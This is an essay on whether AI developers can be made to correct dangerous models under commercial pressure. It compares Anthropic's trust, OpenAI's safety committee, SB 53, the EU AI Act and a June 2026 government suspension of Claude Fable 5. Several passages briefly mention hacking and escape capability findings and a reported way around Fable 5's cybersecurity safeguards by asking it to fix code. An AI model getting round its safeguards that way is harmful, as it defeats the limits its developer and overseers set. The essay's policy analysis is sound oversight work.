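To distinguish a shared alarm from an organizational cause, an investigator would have to compare decisions made on equally strong evidence but under different pressure on the company. Suppose a developer's files contain 40 strong warnings that each called for a correction. Half arrived in ordinary quarters and half in quarters when the company was about to miss a revenue target. If only the evidence matters, the company might make 18 of 20 corrections in both kinds of quarter. If revenue dependence also matters, it might make 18 of 20 in the ordinary quarters and 10 of 20 in the others. The investigator could then check whether the shortfall appears in all three kinds of correction. If it appears only in withdrawals, that would point to a narrower problem.

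The strength of each warning is the difficult part to measure, because a company under pressure may rate its warnings as less serious. An investigator who relied on those ratings would find few strong warnings in the bad quarters and conclude that the company had handled them well, missing the effect of the pressure. It would be better to have experts who don't know the company's decisions or its finances at the time rate the danger again from the original test results.

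A developer would need to keep several kinds of record for this to work:

- every serious warning, with its date and the underlying test results, including warnings that led to nothing
- the corrections that decision-makers considered and rejected, with their estimates of the cost
- the training and release schedule as it stood before each pause, so that a real delay can be told from a planned gap
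- the conditions for restarting, written down before the pause began
- decisions about unrelated faults in the same period

The last of these is the clearest test. A finding about hacking skills gives a company no new reason to correct a model that flatters its users or invents medical advice. If OpenAI also became quicker to fix such faults in September 2026, its general attitude to risk had probably changed. If it corrected only the faults connected with hacking and escape, alarm about the technical finding would be the simpler explanation. The same comparison would work for failures, since a company that ignores warnings about flattery, privacy and security in a single bad quarter is unlikely to have misunderstood three separate technical problems.

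Anthropic's next decision could provide a small test. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. If Anthropic recorded in advance what progress would be enough, an outside reader could compare that standard with the state of the safeguards on the day pretraining begins. Without such a record, the reader could not tell whether a January start meant that the safeguards were finished or that the company was under too much commercial pressure to wait any longer.

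## Decision-makers outside the company's pressures

If a developer's management refuses to make a correction, only someone with authority over management can order one. An independent decision-maker is a person or body that can order a correction and does not depend on management for information, income or authority. Trustees, a committee of directors, a regulator or a government department might qualify. Such a decision-maker can still make mistakes, but it should not make them at the same times and for the same reasons as the company.

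### Four conditions for independence

- **Own information.** The decision-maker can see test results, logs and incident reports that managers have not selected or softened.
- **Separate income.** It does not lose money, shares or future work when the developer's revenue or share price falls.
- **Power to act.** It can order the correction itself, and the developer has to obey.
- **Protection from dismissal.** Neither management nor anyone else who would lose from the correction can remove it or cut its budget.

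One of these was missing in each of three earlier cases. NASA's safety engineers depended on the shuttle program they were supposed to check. The American nuclear regulator had the power to shut down the Davis-Besse plant but did not know how badly the reactor lid had corroded. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return.

Outside critics usually lack power. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Nobody had to act on the score, and Anthropic's valuation rose by hundreds of billions of dollars over the same period.

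### What an outsider changes

The invented two-state company is under pressure 10 percent of the time, gets each correction wrong 10 percent of the time, and gets all three wrong 3.4 percent of the time. Suppose it hands decisions about withdrawal to an outsider who fails 10 percent of the time whatever state the company is in. All three corrections then fail with probability

0.1 × 0.7² × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.033² × 0.1

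which is about 0.5 percent. The outsider is no better at withdrawal than the company was on average. The improvement comes entirely from failing at different times.

Now suppose the outsider relies on the company's reports, which managers soften under pressure. The outsider then fails 40 percent of the time during periods of pressure and 6.7 percent of the time in calm periods, so its overall failure rate is still 10 percent. The joint failure rate falls only to about 2 percent.

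| Who decides on withdrawal | Fails under pressure | Fails otherwise | Fails overall | All three corrections fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 70% | 3.3% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Outsider with its own information | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Outsider relying on company reports | 40% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Less skilled outsider with its own information | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.5% |
| The company, with an outside adviser | 63% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
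| Either the company or an informed outsider | 7% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.3% |

The less skilled outsider is wrong three times as often as the one who relies on company reports, but leaves a lower chance that everything fails. A company that cared only about withdrawals would still choose the outsider who relies on its reports. When management would otherwise have failed to withdraw, the adviser in the table changes its mind in half of cases if the company is not under pressure, but in only a tenth if it is. The adviser therefore makes withdrawals more reliable on average but hardly changes the chance that everything fails.

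Letting either party order a withdrawal gives the best results in the table but also causes more false alarms. If the company would withdraw a safe model 2 percent of the time and the outsider 5 percent, customers would lose a safe model about 7 percent of the time. How much that matters depends on how long each mistaken withdrawal lasts.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trust's five trustees from any financial interest in the company, which has since called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trust holds a single Class T share, which it uses to elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive,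 the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

The trust does well on income and fairly well on information. It can request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and receives regular briefings. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so management has no published way to dismiss them. However, the founders helped select the initial trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), University of Texas law professor Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

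The trust's power to act is much weaker. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can block company decisions, but if trustees cannot manage the company, they would ordinarily have to block decisions through the directors they elect. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that a decision to release a powerful but dangerous model must go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

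Even the trust's majority on Anthropic's board was not in place in early October. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to halt a training run and the other three had voted against, Dario Amodei would have decided. One vacancy could therefore take away the trust's power to outvote the other directors. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again when it went public, so the tie-breaking rule may have changed.

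The seven founders hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Selling more stock cannot dilute it. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class F protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, but it also prevents investors who want more caution from outvoting the people who run the company.

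Accounts differ on who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Employees receive a class of stock that, according to Anthropic, votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Before the prospectus appeared, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reported that the company's charter allowed an override with the approval of 85 percent of voting stock and three-quarters of the board. loops found no such clause in the charter and assumed that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

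If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's protection fails when it is most needed, such as when a long pause would lower the share price. Founders and employees would then lose money, and the company depends on them, as OpenAI depended on its staff in 2023. They might side with the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But the trust is meant to guard against financial pressure, so it shouldn't need the consent of the people who feel that pressure.

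*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued in June that nobody was in a position to tell Anthropic not to start its next training run. It listed three findings that would prove it wrong, including a case in which the company delayed something material and told its shareholders why. Anthropic did that on November 30, when it disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next model, so the claim was too strong by the essay's own test. But Dario Amodei presented the delay as the company's choice. It is therefore evidence that management can stop itself, but provides little evidence about whether the trust could have stopped a management that wanted to proceed.

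### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee power to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

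On paper, this power is more direct than any that Anthropic's trust has. The committee can stop a release without first replacing directors, and weakening its power would mean going back on an agreement with a state official. Anthropic's pause commitment had no such backing when the company dropped it. The power Stokel-Walker describes covers releases and safety procedures, but it does not clearly extend to stopping a training run or removing a model that customers already use. The committee could still refuse to approve the next release until management had dealt with an older fault.

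Normally, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to know when to intervene, and much of what it knows will come from OpenAI's own tests. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders find it hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. OpenAI said its own researchers, rather than the committee, raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

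The committee's income also depends partly on the company. The foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, so a withdrawal that lowered the company's value by $20 billion would cost the foundation $5.2 billion it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where, in Aprill's words, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has reduced this overlap in two cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer.

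### Whistleblowers and regulators

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It helps information reach people outside management, though it gives nobody the power to order a correction. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may not be punished for reporting a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its status, and inform directors of reports at least quarterly.

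The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to private evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026 for talking to METR, as one of them suggests, this part of SB 53 might not have helped them, although other employment laws could apply. It also protects only people whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. An accountant who noticed that managers had suppressed a warning to protect a sales target would need protection from another law.

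Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The Commission's budget does not depend on any developer, and no developer can dismiss its officials.

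The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has produced serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, and evaluating a frontier model takes time and skilled staff. The EU AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has far less power over a dangerous training run than over a dangerous product.

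The fines are a weaker threat than the power to withdraw a model from sale. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer that sells $60 billion a year could be fined up to $1.8 billion. In the worked example, withdrawal under competition cost $15 billion and the expected loss from doing nothing was $10 billion. Even if the company were sure to be fined $1.8 billion, its expected loss from doing nothing would rise only to $11.8 billion, which is still less than the cost of withdrawal, so it would keep the model on sale.

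Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals would extend outside control to training. He called for evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

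Evaluators inside the company could compare a softened report with the test results it summarizes. In the calculation above, the outsider could then have its own information instead of relying on company reports. But the evaluators would also socialize with the people they were checking. Their independence would depend on who paid them, who could remove them, and whether they could send a finding directly to a regulator. An evaluator whose contract the developer renews each year fails the conditions on income and dismissal, however good their access is.

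| Body | Pause training | Withdraw a deployed model | Require retraining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Only through directors | Only through directors | Only through directors | Power to act |
| OpenAI's committee | Not clearly | Can halt new releases | Through safety procedures | Information and income |
| People protected by SB 53 | No | No | No | Power to act |
| European Commission | Little power before sale | Yes, in the EU | Can require lower risk | Speed and information |
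| Regulator under Amodei's proposals | Yes | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Not yet law |

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Late on Friday, June 12, it shut off Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after an order from the US Commerce Department (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

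This was the fastest withdrawal described so far for a model of this importance. It also shows that a leading developer can survive such a withdrawal, since Anthropic went public five months later. But few businesses can have built much on Fable 5 in three days, so, like Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, it had little time to become expensive to remove.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Amazon's chief executive took the problem to the White House, and that at least six companies contacted senior officials within a day. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, but its financial stake did not stop it from raising the problem. The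 government appears to have depended on companies for the warning, though not on the one it was about to restrict.

Officials called the bypass "very serious" but kept their evidence classified. Anthropic described the issue as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, reviewed the public description. The bypass seemed to amount to asking the model to fix code, which defenders do every day, and she judged that other public models could do the same.

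The legal basis was also disputed. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to people who merely use a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Outsiders therefore could not check what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

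The models were still suspended when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared later in June. Fable was evidently back on the market before the autumn, because Mowshowitz lists its data-retention rules among customers' third-quarter complaints. The suspension was far longer than an emergency check requires, unless the safeguards needed rebuilding.

The Commerce Department met most of the conditions for independence. Its income did not come from Anthropic, its order took effect within hours, and Anthropic could not dismiss the officials responsible. Yet nobody outside the government can say whether the order was right. If the classified evidence was strong, Anthropic had left a dangerous model on sale and the department made the correction Anthropic should have made. If Moussouris was right, the department withdrew a model that needed at most a small repair. The four conditions protect a decision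 from the developer's pressures, but the decision-maker can still be swayed by its own.

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It therefore did not object in principle to an outside body withdrawing a model. The June order was as fast as such a process would need to be, but it had almost no transparency.

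### Agreements that reduce race pressure

An outside body can overrule a company that fears its rivals, and an agreement among the rivals could reduce that fear. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all then study the capability and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

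The pausing proposal has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. A shared auditor would also supply independent information, as long as no single developer could dismiss the auditor.

In the worked example, competition raised the cost of a pause to $12 billion, which was too much for the company. If its rivals paused for the same period, the cost would fall back toward $4 billion and the company would pause out of self-interest. But withdrawing a product would still cost $15 billion if rivals could keep selling similar ones. An agreement that covers only research would therefore not reduce the cost of a withdrawal, the company's most visible correction.

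OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026, for shared safety standards could work in the same way if the standards applied to products as well as training. So could Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, because no developer loses its position if every developer has to wait. Neither would make a developer less dependent on its revenue or more willing to hear bad news from its staff.

If an agreement halved the time that the two-state company spends under pressure, all three corrections would fail 1.7 percent of the time. Also having an informed outsider decide on withdrawals would lower that to about 0.3 percent, so the two measures work better together than either alone.

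Agreements between developers also have problems. Competitors who agree to restrict their output may break competition law, an obstacle that Alaga and Schuett take seriously. A developer far behind the leaders loses little from a general pause, so it might raise an alarm too readily. A leader might avoid running a test that could stop its own work. Each developer also needs to know that its rivals have stopped. Anthropic's research institute argued in June that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop at once, with some way to verify that they had.

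### Objections to outside control

Governments also face competitive pressure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the White House withdrew a tougher draft of an executive order on AI because it feared falling behind China, and that the final version ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models. Weeks later, the administration used export controls to decide who could use two models. A government that fears losing to another country may refuse to order a pause just when its developers are unwilling to pause themselves.

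Suppose, in the two-state calculation, that a government can order any of the three corrections when the company fails to make it, and that the government has the same failure rates as the company and also spends 10 percent of its time under pressure. If the two come under pressure independently, all three corrections fail about 0.12 percent of the time. If they always come under pressure together, the figure is 1.2 percent, which is ten times as high but about a third of the 3.4 percent for the company alone. The shared race therefore removes much of the benefit of government control. The benefit would disappear entirely only if the government never acted against a pressured company, and the June order suggests that it sometimes will.

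Political motives can also lead to the opposite mistake, an unnecessary correction. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk months before the June order. In late March, federal judge Rita Lin blocked that designation, finding it was probably retaliation for the company's public disagreement with the government, although a second, parallel designation survived an appeal. The dispute gave people who remembered it good reason to wonder about the motive for the June order.

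Courts can check such motives, but slowly. Lin's ruling came about a month after the designation, while Anthropic had to turn off its models within hours. I think the best answer is an order that expires. For example, a regulator could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after 14 days unless the regulator showed its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary. This would be as fast as the June order but would limit the damage from a mistaken or vindictive one. It would suit a sudden danger better than a slow one, for which 14 days might be too short to gather convincing evidence.

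Outsiders may also know too little to decide well. A company's engineers have watched a model for months, while a regulator may have a few reports and a week. Even permanent access doesn't guarantee that outsiders will know enough. The American nuclear regulator had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. How much this weakens the case for outsiders depends on which mistake is worse. The less skilled outsider in the table failed 30 percent of the time and still cut the chance of total failure by more than half. However, that outsider should be a second person who can order a stop, not a replacement for the engineers who understand the model.

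Common rules may favor the companies that are already ahead. Suppose that evaluating a model and documenting the results costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $60 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. The leading developers also know more about the rules than anyone else and will help to write them. Smaller competitors therefore have reason to be suspicious when OpenAI and Anthropic propose standards for the whole industry.

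Thresholds solve much of this problem. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a rule that applies only to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups. A small company close to the frontier is a harder case. Its models may be as dangerous as the leaders', but the same tests would take a far larger share of its income. Exempting it would recreate the careless rival that developers cite as a reason not to pause. A fee on the largest developers could fund the small company's tests, so it would face the same rule without paying the same bill.
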